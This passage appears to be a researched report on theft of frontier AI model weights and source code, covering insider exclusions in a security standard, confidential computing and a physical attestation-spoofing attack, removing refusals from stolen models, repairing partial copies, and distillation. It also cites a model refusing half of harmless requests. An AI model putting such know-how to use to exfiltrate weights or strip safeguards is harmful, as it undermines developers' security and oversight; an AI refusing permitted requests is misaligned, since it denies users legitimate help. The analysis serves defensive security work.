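Anthropic's employees replied that the company applied the standard to every cloud it used. They also pointed to the standard's exclusion for insiders. On 14 May 2025, shortly before the standard took effect, Anthropic had changed a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders". The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated ones controlled by a state. One employee said he counted partners' staff as sophisticated insiders if they had permission to access the weights. He thought the standard did cover staff who had only physical access to the machines, and believed Anthropic was well protected against them.

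Others defended the cloud companies. Amazon, for example, designs its servers so that its own administrators cannot log in and read a customer's data, and an outside security firm has reviewed the design. Stealing a customer's model would also be a serious crime, and getting caught could cost a cloud company far more than the model was worth.

The critics had the better argument about the wording. The footnote defined sophisticated insiders as those who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Read literally, this could exclude data centre technicians whom the employee considered covered. Anthropic's 2025 report also treats cloud companies as outsiders. It lists attacks on them as a threat to Anthropic's supply chain, and it requires partners that run Anthropic's models to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. The employee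 admitted he did not know why the footnote was worded that way and said he would push for a clearer version.

It is harder to say whether a theft would have succeeded, because that depends on how the partners had set up the machines, which Anthropic said it could not discuss. Amazon's design is good evidence that an administrator at a keyboard could not steal the weights, but weaker evidence that a team with tools and an opened server could not. RAND's benchmarks suggest that ordinary cloud arrangements are not secure enough against the strongest attackers. At SL3, the machines that store weights must not be shared with other organisations, and Nevo and colleagues suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4's storage rules.

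The disputed policy is no longer in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes it as a series of if-then commitments, in which a more capable model triggered stricter safeguards. Under version 3, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that assess the danger from its models given the protections in place. The first report has a section on weight security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on a later report, says concern about AI-assisted hacking also drove changes to that report's appendix on weight security. The new policy does not settle who can reach the weights, however, because a cloud partner's staff can still get to the machines.

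### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is the main technical defence against untrusted staff in a data centre. It creates a protected area in the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's administrator can't look into. In its usual form, the processor encrypts all data it sends to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back.

To protect weights, the system also needs a way to check the machine before giving it the key:

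1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. When an inference server starts, its processor calculates a fingerprint of the software that it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret built into the chip. This is called attestation.
3. The key server compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software and sends the key only if they match.
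4. The inference server decrypts the weights inside the protected area and sends out only answers.

If an administrator adds a program that copies the weights, the fingerprint changes and the key never arrives. But if the approved software itself has a function for exporting weights, the hardware won't stop the export. Nevo and colleagues therefore require that only audited code can run in the protected area and that it can output nothing except the model's responses. They also want the key to be created inside the protected area and never leave it.

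In mid-2024, the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but they did not think it was ready for everyday use on GPUs. The first NVIDIA GPUs to support it, the H100 series, encrypted data on its way to and from the processor but not in the GPU's own memory. That memory is hard to tap because it is in the same package as the chip. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for the links between GPUs, which is needed when a model is split across eight of them.

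Several large companies had adopted the technology by 2026, mostly to protect their users' data. Microsoft rents out confidential GPU servers. Meta uses them for AI features in WhatsApp, so that it can't read the messages the AI processes, and Google has a similar service built on its own chips. Google also offers its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres. This is closer to the problem of weight theft, because the hardware is meant to hide Google's weights from the customer as well as keeping the customer's data private from Google. Anthropic published a design study with the security company Pattern Labs in 2025, but the study does not show that Anthropic's commercial service works this way.

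In October 2025, American researchers published work on a device they had built for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. From this traffic they recovered secrets that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. An attacker with those secrets can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the researchers showed that this also undermines the checks for NVIDIA's GPUs. A key server would then send the key to a machine that the attacker can read.

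The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its main software, so it would not help an ordinary intruder in another country. Intel and AMD responded that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. But confidential computing is supposed to keep out some people who work in the data centre and can open the machines. Nevo and colleagues had anticipated this problem. Their SL4 benchmark calls for hardware that resists physical attack, and for enough guards and electronic checks to stop even two people acting together from reaching the machines without further approval.

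## What can a thief do with a complete copy?

A thief with a complete copy of a frontier model's weights can use the model right after loading them onto suitable machines. If the thief has only the training code, even a complete copy, they still have to train the model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their comparison of weights and insights on how a thief can use each. A thief can run and adapt stolen weights without doing any research, but can reuse a stolen insight in one model after another. Their example of an insight is using human ratings to teach a model to follow instructions. Someone who had stolen that technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

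A thief needs chips, data and engineers to make full use of the insights. A thief without these might sell an insight to someone better equipped, or use it to fix a single weakness in an existing system.

### Running a stolen model

To run the model, a thief mainly needs enough fast memory. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter (1 TB) just fits on a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, which have 141 GB of memory each, or about 1.13 TB in all. That leaves 128 GB for working memory, most of which holds intermediate results for each token of the conversations in progress. If each token needs 100 kilobytes, a conversation of 100,000 tokens (a short book) needs 10 GB, and the server has room for about twelve such conversations. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model would leave room for about sixty. Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, would need two such servers.

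One server is also fast enough for one user. To produce a token, the chips have to read every weight the model uses from memory, and eight H200s can read about 38 TB a second. A model that used all 1 TB of its weights for every token could therefore produce up to about 38 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read. Models that use only a few of their experts for each token can go faster.

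A small company or a criminal group could afford to rent the chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the H800, a somewhat older chip. At $3 an hour each, eight chips would cost about $210,000 for a year of continuous use. H200s may cost more, and a thief who rents them risks the cloud company noticing what they are running.

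Serving the public costs far more. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving its customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is about $13 million a day, some 23,000 times the cost of the single server.

A thief who sold access to the model would struggle to compete with a large provider. A large provider reads each weight once and applies it to many conversations at the same time, so each answer costs it less. In a short personal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that even a state like Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices. Selling access would also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspected. A thief is therefore more likely to use the model privately.

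A state could still make extensive private use of a stolen model. *Our latest work*, a list of studies by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, gives a median estimate that smuggled AI chips in China were equivalent to 660,000 NVIDIA H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million in all. One per cent of that total is 20,000 chips, and if all were H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, they could hold 1,250 copies of the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits.

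### Why the developer loses control

A developer controls how its model is used partly through the service that provides access to it. The developer can log prompts, screen them with separate software, limit how much each customer uses and close the accounts of people who break its rules. These controls run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy running elsewhere.

Refusals are different because training puts them in the weights, so the thief copies them too. But further training can remove them, so they do little to stop someone who holds the weights. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, made this point in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

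Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's supervision, as a thief could with a stolen one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a consultant at GuidePoint Security, who says hackers on Russian-language forums are discussing how easily they can get the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. This shows that some users look for ways around the model's refusals, but it isn't evidence of successful attacks.

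A developer can't recall a stolen copy. It can withdraw the model from its own service or correct a dangerous flaw in the next version, but neither changes the thief's files. If the thief passes them on, as happened with LLaMA, there may soon be too many copies to trace. The disadvantage for the thief is that the copy won't improve or gain knowledge of later events unless the thief trains it further.

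### Three uses of stolen source code

A thief can search the source code for security flaws that the owner doesn't know about. For instance, a program may check the length of a user's name in one place but not in another, and an attacker may be able to exploit the missing check. If other organisations run the product, each of them becomes a possible target, as with F5's BIG-IP.

AI has made searching source code for vulnerabilities much faster. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it had fixed in all of 2025. Firefox's code is public, so the result suggests what a thief could do with a closed product's stolen code.

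However, having the source code may matter less than it used to. In another test, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview recent security fixes and had it work out how to attack computers that had not yet installed them. It succeeded for 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code was not available. The success rates were close, at 44 and 38 per cent, but the products and types of attack differed. Because a fix already points to the flaw, the test also provides little evidence of how much source code helps in finding a flaw that nobody has fixed.

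An intruder who stays in a repository also sees fixes before customers get them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but not yet in the released browser. Only the company's staff should see a closed product's unreleased fixes, so an intruder in its repository would get the same head start.

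**Harvesting passwords and keys.** At the rate in the GitHub estimate cited earlier, a repository with 100,000 commits would have about 550 that contain unprotected secrets. Many of those secrets will no longer work, but a single valid key may open a system worth more than the code, such as the one where an AI company stores its model weights.

A competitor with stolen source code can study how the product works and build something similar, or compile the code and run it. Selling the result openly is risky wherever the owner can sue, so a thief gains most by using the code internally or in a country whose courts are unlikely to intervene.

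The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how China stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost more than $50 billion, and built a similar-looking aircraft. The resemblance doesn't show how much the theft helped. China also needed factories, materials and experienced engineers to build the aircraft, just as a thief with an AI company's training code needs much more than the code to produce a model.

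### Why training code does not yield a model

Training code contains the procedure for correcting the weights but not the results, so a thief who runs it starts with random weights.

The thief then needs the training data. Nevo mentioned a rumour that GPT-4's came to more than ten terabytes, which would make it larger than the model itself. A thief could collect public web text instead, but would lack the material that the developer had bought, cleaned or generated, and may learn little from the code about how to choose data.

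Computing power is a bigger obstacle. The server with eight H200s can run a trillion-parameter model, but it could not realistically train one. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years. Even if an H200 works three times as fast as the chips of that time, the server would need about 40 years to do every thousand GPU-years of that work.

Newer models cost much more to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data to July 2026, puts the most expensive training run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The figure covers hardware and energy for the run but excludes staff. In 2024, Epoch AI found that staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing the frontier models it studied.

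The final run is also a small part of what a developer spends on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this in 2024, and that about $500 million of it went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. Final runs took 12 per cent of this spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies.

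A competitor who already knows what works can skip some of the experiments, so stolen training code or research notes could save a great deal of money. If learning from the leaders does let companies skip experiments, those companies should spend a larger share of their computing budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it. Nobody has measured how much of the other $4.5 billion a thief with OpenAI's code would have saved.

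### How long each stays valuable

Stolen weights give a thief a lead until others can get an equally good model legally. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On that estimate, someone who steals a model on the day of its release can use it for about four months before an equally good model is free to download, or about seven months if they steal it three months before release.

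The true gap may be longer. *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which many thieves would want. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The analysis acknowledges that some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. The newsletter Interconnects adds that Epoch AI's index uses simple test set-ups rather than the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

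Nevo argued in 2024 that a theft might put an attacker years ahead. That is hard to reconcile with these lags, unless open developers stop publishing their best models. He also argued that a stolen model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after the developer has released a better one, and this argument has held up better. But once an open model can do the same harm, the theft no longer adds much to the danger.

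Insights vary more in how long they stay useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A typical efficiency trick from two years ago has therefore probably been overtaken or become common knowledge, although a thief would still have any models built with it in the meantime.

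Flaws in source code can last far longer than either. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed one that was 20 years old, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The same report suggests such flaws may not last as long in future. With access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months. A thief who waits to use a stolen flaw now runs a greater risk that the owner will find it first.

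| What the thief has | What ends its value | How long that may take |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, as a lead over others | An equally good open model | About four to eight months from release |
| Weights, as a working tool | Better models make it obsolete | Years for some uses |
| An algorithmic insight | Others discover or surpass it | Weeks to years |
| An unknown flaw in a product | The owner fixes it and customers update | Days to decades |
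| A password or key | The owner changes it | Minutes to years |
| A product design | The product becomes outdated | Often years |

### Which is the greater prize?

For most thieves, the weights are more useful than the source code. A criminal group, a terrorist organisation or a state without a strong AI industry can't use a better training method, but it can run a stolen model on a rented or purchased server. In 2024, RAND called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they combine its investment in data, algorithms and computing power in one set of files. A thief who copies them benefits from that investment without having to repeat it.

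Open models weaken this argument. Banerjee thinks another state might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts they are worth much if a free model is only a couple of months behind. A thief without special needs would do better to wait for an open model to catch up. Stealing the weights makes most sense for someone who wants a particular capability before open models have it, such as an intelligence service looking for flaws in an enemy's software.

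A state with strong laboratories has more reason to want the insights. The leading open models of 2026 come mostly from Chinese companies, so stealing a newly released American model would move China ahead by roughly the four-month lag, and it would have to steal the next one to keep up. An insight could improve every model its laboratories train.

Insights from the copy would also let Chinese developers do more training with their scarce chips. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, smuggling has increased the total by half. At the historical rate of progress, insights that save four to five months of research would have the same effect on training, because they would cut the computing power it needs by a third. The gain comes only from insights that Chinese researchers don't already have, and it doesn't extend to other uses of the chips.

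Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how insights can make up for a shortage of hardware. Its models of late 2024 and early 2025 competed with leading American ones on several tests, although it had reportedly trained them with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. But the $5.6 million figure for its V3 model covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Even a very efficient developer needed far more equipment than a typical criminal group could afford.

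Companies might also gain more from insights than from weights. A competitor that secretly served a stolen model would risk discovery every time a customer used it, while a stolen training technique may leave no visible trace in the product. Many organisations outside the leading laboratories also have chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest is spread among many owners, few of whom have enough in one place to train a frontier model.

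Unreleased models are an exception to the case for insights. Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times as fast and that its developer uses only internally. A state that stole it could use it in its own laboratories to help produce new insights. He thinks stealing the model might not be worthwhile for a state if it gave no such boost. Examining the weights directly would teach the state's researchers little beyond the model's architecture.

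Banerjee expects that anyone able to steal a developer's weights has probably taken many of its algorithmic secrets as well. Someone who takes algorithmic secrets is less likely to have the weights too, because an employee can memorize a training technique and take it to a competitor without ever having had access to the weights.

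## What is an incomplete copy worth?

If defenders interrupt a theft of source code, the part already copied may be all the thief wanted. The value of a partial copy of model weights depends on which part was copied, and an arbitrary half of a model can be almost useless. A rough copy of all the weights is usually worth more than an exact copy of some of them.

Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is "far less valuable" than a complete one, and they count every interrupted theft as a failure when estimating the risk. If half a model were enough, their estimate would understate the risk. In their text-only case, copying half of the uncompressed weights would take 3,000 days instead of 6,000, and the chance of finishing undetected would rise from 0.25 per cent to 5 per cent.

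### A single file, key or idea

Programmers divide source code into files that they can read and change separately, so one file can be useful without the rest. It may show how a product checks passwords, or contain a flaw that an attacker can use against every customer who runs the product. If the file contains a password or key, its value also depends on what that password or key gives access to.

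The value of a random fragment of a repository still depends on luck. By the GitHub estimate cited earlier, a random 1 per cent of a repository with 100,000 commits would contain five or six unprotected secrets, many of them out of date. Thieves can improve their chances by searching, as the SolarWinds intruders did at Microsoft. A fragment is worth least to someone who wants to run the stolen program, because a compiler normally stops when a necessary file is missing.

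According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some insights, such as a new prompt format, take only a few sentences to explain, while a custom training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code. RAND's experts thought the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. Its central formula fits on one line: softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The model compares each token with the others and mixes in information from those that match best.

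RAND concludes that important insights have no natural "size defense", meaning that they are not protected by being too large to copy easily. Someone who overheard a training formula would still need the means to train a model with it, but techniques for improving a finished model take fewer resources to use, and a small team could apply one to an open model.

### Models with missing layers

A language model passes a list of numbers through its layers in order. Each layer calculates a correction from the list it receives and adds it:

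output of a layer = its input + a correction calculated from that input

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to explain what happens when a layer is missing. Without layer 20, layer 21 receives the output of layer 19. Training adjusted layer 21's weights to different input, so its correction may be wrong, and that error would affect the input to every later layer.

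Losing even a small correction can matter. Suppose the list is a single number that starts at 1. Layer 1 adds 0.1, and layer 2 adds ten times the amount by which its input exceeds 1, so the result is 1.1 + 1 = 2.1. Without layer 1, layer 2 adds nothing and the result is 1, less than half of what it was.

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for OLMo, an open model. Layer 16 changes its input very little, yet removing it alone cut accuracy by an average of 66 per cent across ten datasets. The damage can also depend on the task. Removing layer 14 cut accuracy by about 41 per cent on a mathematics dataset and 1 per cent on a programming one.

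Other layers matter much less. Gromov and colleagues removed the layers whose output was most similar to their input, then repaired the model with a little further training. Llama-2-70B could lose up to roughly half of its layers before its multiple-choice scores collapsed to the level of guessing, while Qwen models could lose only about a fifth. Mathematical reasoning got worse with any removal, so the multiple-choice scores overstate what the reduced models could still do.

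*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) measured the losses and the repair separately for several skills in four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives the results for school mathematics and for function calling, which means asking another program to do something in exactly the right format. Scores are percentages of the intact model's score.

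| Model and missing layers | Skill | Before retraining | After 1 million tokens | After 4.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2 of 16 | Function calling | 0 | 88 | 90 |
| | Mathematics | 7 | 38 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7 of 28 | Function calling | 0 | 54 | 62 |
| | Mathematics | 0 | 21 | 29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, 4 of 24 | Function calling | 5 | 93 | 77 |
| | Mathematics | 6 | 15 | 34 |
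| OLMo-2-1B, 2 of 16 | Function calling | 4 | 97 | 98 |
| | Mathematics | 2 | 21 | 37 |

The repair took so little compute that the researchers did much of it on laptop GPUs. It restored most of the function calling in three of the four models, but mathematical ability recovered slowly. Dhoka and colleagues warn that their training examples closely resembled the test questions, so the models may have recovered less than their scores indicate.

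A thief would start from a worse position than the researchers in these experiments, who had the complete model. They used it to choose the least important layers to remove and to write the answers for the retraining. A thief whose connection breaks halfway can't choose which layers are missing. The missing half might include a layer like OLMo's layer 16, or the final layer, which Gromov and colleagues say never to drop. Nobody has published a comparable repair of a frontier model, so the results from small models are weak evidence of how much a repair would restore in one.

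### Models with missing experts

In many large models, most of the weights belong to subnetworks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If an expert is missing, the router can select another, so the model still runs. How well it works depends on which experts are left.

Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. One of the models they studied, Qwen3-235B, has 128 experts in each of its 94 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. They kept some of the experts and tested the reduced model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Their best method runs the full model on similar problems, selects the experts that together best reproduce each layer's output, and adjusts their weights to make up for the missing experts.

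| Experts kept in each layer | Chosen at random | Chosen by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 128 | 0.67% | 94.67% |
| 48 of 128 | 1.13% | 96.13% |
| 64 of 128 | 0.60% | 96.47% |
| All 128 | 97.60% | 97.60% |

The random half fails because, on average, it lacks four of the eight experts that the router would have chosen in each layer. The chance that all eight are present in a given layer is about 0.3 per cent, and the model has 94 layers. Even with a random three quarters of its experts, the model scored zero on a programming test.

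GLM-4.5-Air was less fragile. With a random half of its experts, it still scored 27 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 98 per cent for the full model. An intruder who could read the memory of only some of a server's GPUs might well get an arbitrary set of experts, and these results suggest that such a set would be a poor substitute for the full model.

Half of a model, if selected for one kind of work, is useful mainly for that work. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, kept the half of Qwen3.6-35B's experts that contributed most to programming. The reduced model solved as many problems as the full one on one programming test, but was much worse at predicting ordinary conversation. Its perplexity on conversation rose from 5.2 to 12.0, which is roughly the difference between choosing among five equally likely tokens and choosing among twelve.

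Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) report in *REAP the Experts* that much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, lost almost none of their programming ability when half their experts were removed. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) reports that removing half the experts, selected by the same method, lowered scores on other tasks, by 22 points for writing descriptions and 25 for email templates. It advises against removing more than a quarter of the experts from products that generate text.

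Choosing the right half also takes work. Jha found that the best selection method for Qwen3.6-35B lost 16.5 points on Google's Gemma-4-26B, where a different method lost almost nothing. A thief would have to run the whole model on suitable tasks to learn which experts matter. Someone who can do that on the victim's server already has access to all the weights, and can make a rough copy of all of them instead.

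### Some weights exactly or all weights roughly

Jha compared the two kinds of copy at similar sizes. The table shows the percentage of problems that each version of Qwen3.6-35B solved at the first attempt on two programming tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The random half has as many parameters as the chosen half, so it takes up the same space.

| Copy | Size | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
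| All weights, 8 bits | 38 GB | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| All weights, 4 bits | 22.3 GB | 88.4 | 75.9 |
| Chosen half of the experts, 8 bits | 19.8 GB | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| Random half of the experts, 8 bits | 19.8 GB | 31.1 | 27.8 |
| All weights, 3 bits | 17.1 GB | 89.0 | 77.5 |
| All weights, 2 bits | 13.5 GB | 84.8 | 75.4 |
| Chosen half of the experts, 5 bits | 13.3 GB | 91.5 | 74.9 |

The 3-bit copy of all the weights is smaller than the 8-bit copy of the chosen half and does better on MBPP+. Rounding introduces small errors throughout the model, but many of them cancel out, whereas the remaining experts may not be able to compensate for a missing one.

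The chosen half catches up only when the copy must be so small that the whole model would have to be reduced to 2 bits, and even then the evidence is mixed. A different 2-bit version of the whole model scored 89.6 on HumanEval+, close enough to the chosen half's score that the difference could be due to chance. When Jha let each model try once to correct its failed programs, that 2-bit version solved 86.0 per cent of all the problems, about the same as the 8-bit original. Both tests measure programming, and Jha had chosen the experts for programming, so the rough copy would probably do comparatively better on a broader test.

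Retraining can recover some of the performance lost when more of the model is missing. With only a quarter of its experts, the same model scored 78.7 on HumanEval+. Training it on 1,863 answers from the full model raised the score to 84.1, recovering about half of the loss. On MBPP+, the same training recovered less than a quarter.

A thief could also misjudge what a fragment is worth. The random half predicted the next token of programming text slightly better than the full model, but it could write few working programs. This is another reason to distrust claims about compressed models based only on numerical error, such as Brown and colleagues' suggestion about Llama-3-70B.

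### One recovered layer in a smaller model

A thief who steals a model slowly might copy different layers in different weeks. Regularly reshuffling the weights, a defence described earlier, is meant to make those pieces incompatible. Brown and colleagues credit the idea to a 2023 document by Buck Shlegeris. They tested a version of it on the attention mechanism, which in effect multiplies two tables of weights together.

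The principle works with single numbers. Suppose the two weights are 3 and 4. The developer stores them as 6 and 2 on Monday and as 1.5 and 8 on Tuesday. The product is still 12 on both days, so the model's answers stay the same. A thief who takes the 6 on Monday and the 8 on Tuesday gets a product of 48 instead of 12.

The weakness of this defence is that the product never changes, so a thief who copies both tables on the same day can use the product to bring layers from different days into a common form. The result still isn't a working layer, because some of the information needed to fit it into the model is missing and the thief has to recover it by training.

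To see how hard that is, Brown and colleagues took one layer from Qwen2.5-1.5B and placed it inside Qwen2.5-0.5B, a smaller model from the same family. The two models use lists of different lengths, so the researchers added tables to convert between them and trained only those tables. Within tens of training steps, the small model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, recovered. Training was much harder when they tried to relearn the whole larger model from separately recovered layers.

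The experiment is weak evidence about the value of a stolen layer. The smaller model was complete and already worked, so its recovery does not show that the layer carried over any of the larger model's abilities. Brown and colleagues also did not take the final step of their proposed attack, moving the repaired layers back into the larger model one at a time. The thief would also need a suitable smaller model, which is easy to find in an open family such as Qwen but may not be publicly available for a closed one. Reshuffling offers less protection than it first seems to, but nobody has shown that a thief can cheaply rebuild a frontier model from such pieces.

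### Checkpoints, add-ons and sibling models

An earlier checkpoint of a model contains every layer, so it runs, only less well than the finished model. One from late in the main training run may be unable to follow instructions, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques applied after this stage can greatly improve a model at low cost. It may also lack the refusals that developers usually add later. A checkpoint's weights take up as much space as the finished model's, so a thief has just as much to copy. But a checkpoint may be easier to reach, or may belong to a model that the developer has not yet released.

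Fine-tuning can produce a much smaller file. Instead of changing a large table directly, developers often leave it as it is and train two thin tables whose product they add to it:

new table = original table + thin table A × thin table B

For a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, A might have 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and B 16 rows and 10,000 columns. Together they hold 320,000 numbers, compared with 100 million in the original. To repair the model with a quarter of its experts, Jha trained 95 million new weights, or 0.86 per cent of the model. At 16 bits each, they would take up about 190 MB.

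Such an add-on is useless without the model it was made for. If that model is open, the thief can download it, and the add-on contains everything the company contributed. If the model is closed, the add-on is worth stealing mainly for someone who already has a copy of the model.

The cheaper model that a company offers alongside its flagship is a complete model. With 30 billion parameters at 16 bits each, it would take up 60 GB, a small fraction of the flagship's size. Greenblatt's argument implies that egress limits protect such a model less well because it is small compared with the text it produces. But open models may also match it sooner, which would shorten the time it is worth stealing.

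### What a customer can learn without breaking in

Anyone with an account can study a model's behaviour. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, outsiders may be able to infer parts of a model's architecture from its published test results, its answers and how long it takes to produce them. Some ideas are obvious from the product; their example is reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Others, such as a subtle training trick, may leave no visible trace.

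A customer can calculate the weights of a very simple model from its answers. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a logistic classifier in 2016, in work cited by Brown and colleagues. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With two inputs there are three unknown numbers, so three questions are enough. Suppose the probability is 50 per cent when both inputs are 0, 73 per cent when only the first is 1, and 27 per cent when only the second is 1. These probabilities correspond to totals of 0, 1 and −1, so the constant is 0 and the weights are 1 and −1.

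A language model has many layers with further calculations between them, so its weights cannot be worked out from its answers this simply. The last layer is the most exposed, because its output directly determines the probability of each token. Brown and colleagues report that in 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact last layer of a commercial language model through its public interface.

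That theft of weights required no intrusion, but it took only a very small share of them. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and passes lists of 10,000 numbers between its layers, the final table holds a billion weights, or 0.1 per cent of a trillion-parameter model. The table cannot produce an answer without the layers before it, but its dimensions reveal the length of those lists, which developers of closed models may prefer to keep secret.

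In distillation, an imitator tries to copy what a model can do without copying its weights. The imitator sends the model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. Developers commonly use the same technique to make cheaper versions of their own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name distillation from reasoning models as one of the innovations behind DeepSeek's success.

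How closely an imitation matches the original depends partly on the model the imitator starts with. Brown and colleagues conclude that models distilled through a public interface typically perform significantly worse than the original, but the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024. The more recent repair experiments show how much a model can learn from the original's answers. In those experiments, though, the learner already contained a large part of the original's weights, which an ordinary imitator doesn't have.

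An imitator can also choose which behaviour to copy. Qwen2.5-1.5B refuses 97 per cent of the unsafe requests in one test, but also 51 per cent of the harmless ones. When Dhoka and colleagues repaired the damaged copy with answers that included refusals, it again refused more than half of the harmless requests. When they left the refusals out, it refused 6 per cent of the harmless requests and 50 per cent of the unsafe ones.

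Distillation could also make a partial theft more valuable. A thief with a damaged copy could use a customer account to collect answers from the intact model and train the copy on them. Jha's repair needed fewer than 2,000 answers, which would hardly stand out in a service's ordinary traffic, though a frontier model would presumably need many more.

### Fragments of code and weights compared

The table assumes that the thief has only the item listed and whatever is freely available to the public.

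| Fragment | What it gives a thief | What limits its value |
|---|---|---|
| Password or key from a repository | Access to whatever it opens | The owner may have changed it |
| Single source file | A readable method, perhaps an exploitable flaw | It rarely runs alone |
| Idea described in conversation | A technique to use in many models | Using it may take chips, data and engineers |
| One layer from the middle of a model | Very little | It needs the layers around it |
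| Arbitrary half of the experts | A model that runs but fails most tasks | Repair is uncertain |
| Half of the experts, chosen for one task | Nearly full performance on that task | Weaker elsewhere; choosing requires the whole model |
| All weights at 3 or 4 bits | Most of the model's abilities | Still a large amount of data |
| Earlier checkpoint | A complete but less capable model | As large as the finished weights |
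| Fine-tuning add-on | A company's changes to a model | Useless without that model |
| Cheaper sibling model | A complete, smaller model | Open models may soon match it |
| Final layer, recovered through the interface | The model's internal width and a small share of its weights | It cannot produce answers |
| Answers collected through the interface | Training material for an imitation | The imitation is usually weaker |

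## Which tactics have to change for weights?

Intruders can get into a company in much the same ways whether they want source code or weights. They need different tactics to copy the weights and get them out if the developer keeps them on servers, stores the decryption keys separately and limits outbound traffic. Without those defences, they can steal a model much as others have stolen code.

### Getting in

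Anthropic's 2025 threat model lists six types of attack. Four are ways of getting in: through employees' devices, suppliers, physical intrusion, and cloud servers or services. Almost any technology company could list the same four. Deceptive messages, guessed passwords and tainted updates work on an AI developer for the same reasons they worked on Google and Microsoft.

Stealing source code can also be a step towards stealing better-protected data. In August 2022, intruders took source code and technical documents from LastPass, which makes a password manager. They then targeted an engineer, one of four people with the keys to the company's cloud backups. According to RAND, they got into the engineer's home computer through a media program that had missed a security update for more than two years, and recorded the engineer's password. An intruder could likewise learn from an AI company's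 code where the weights are and which software handles the keys.

### Collecting the files

In many code thefts, one developer's account was enough to reach the source code. According to press coverage of Operation Aurora, the intruders went from developers' computers to the repository those developers used. At an AI company that keeps its weights on servers, a similar account would give access to the code but not the weights. The intruder would also have to reach the training cluster's storage or a running inference server.

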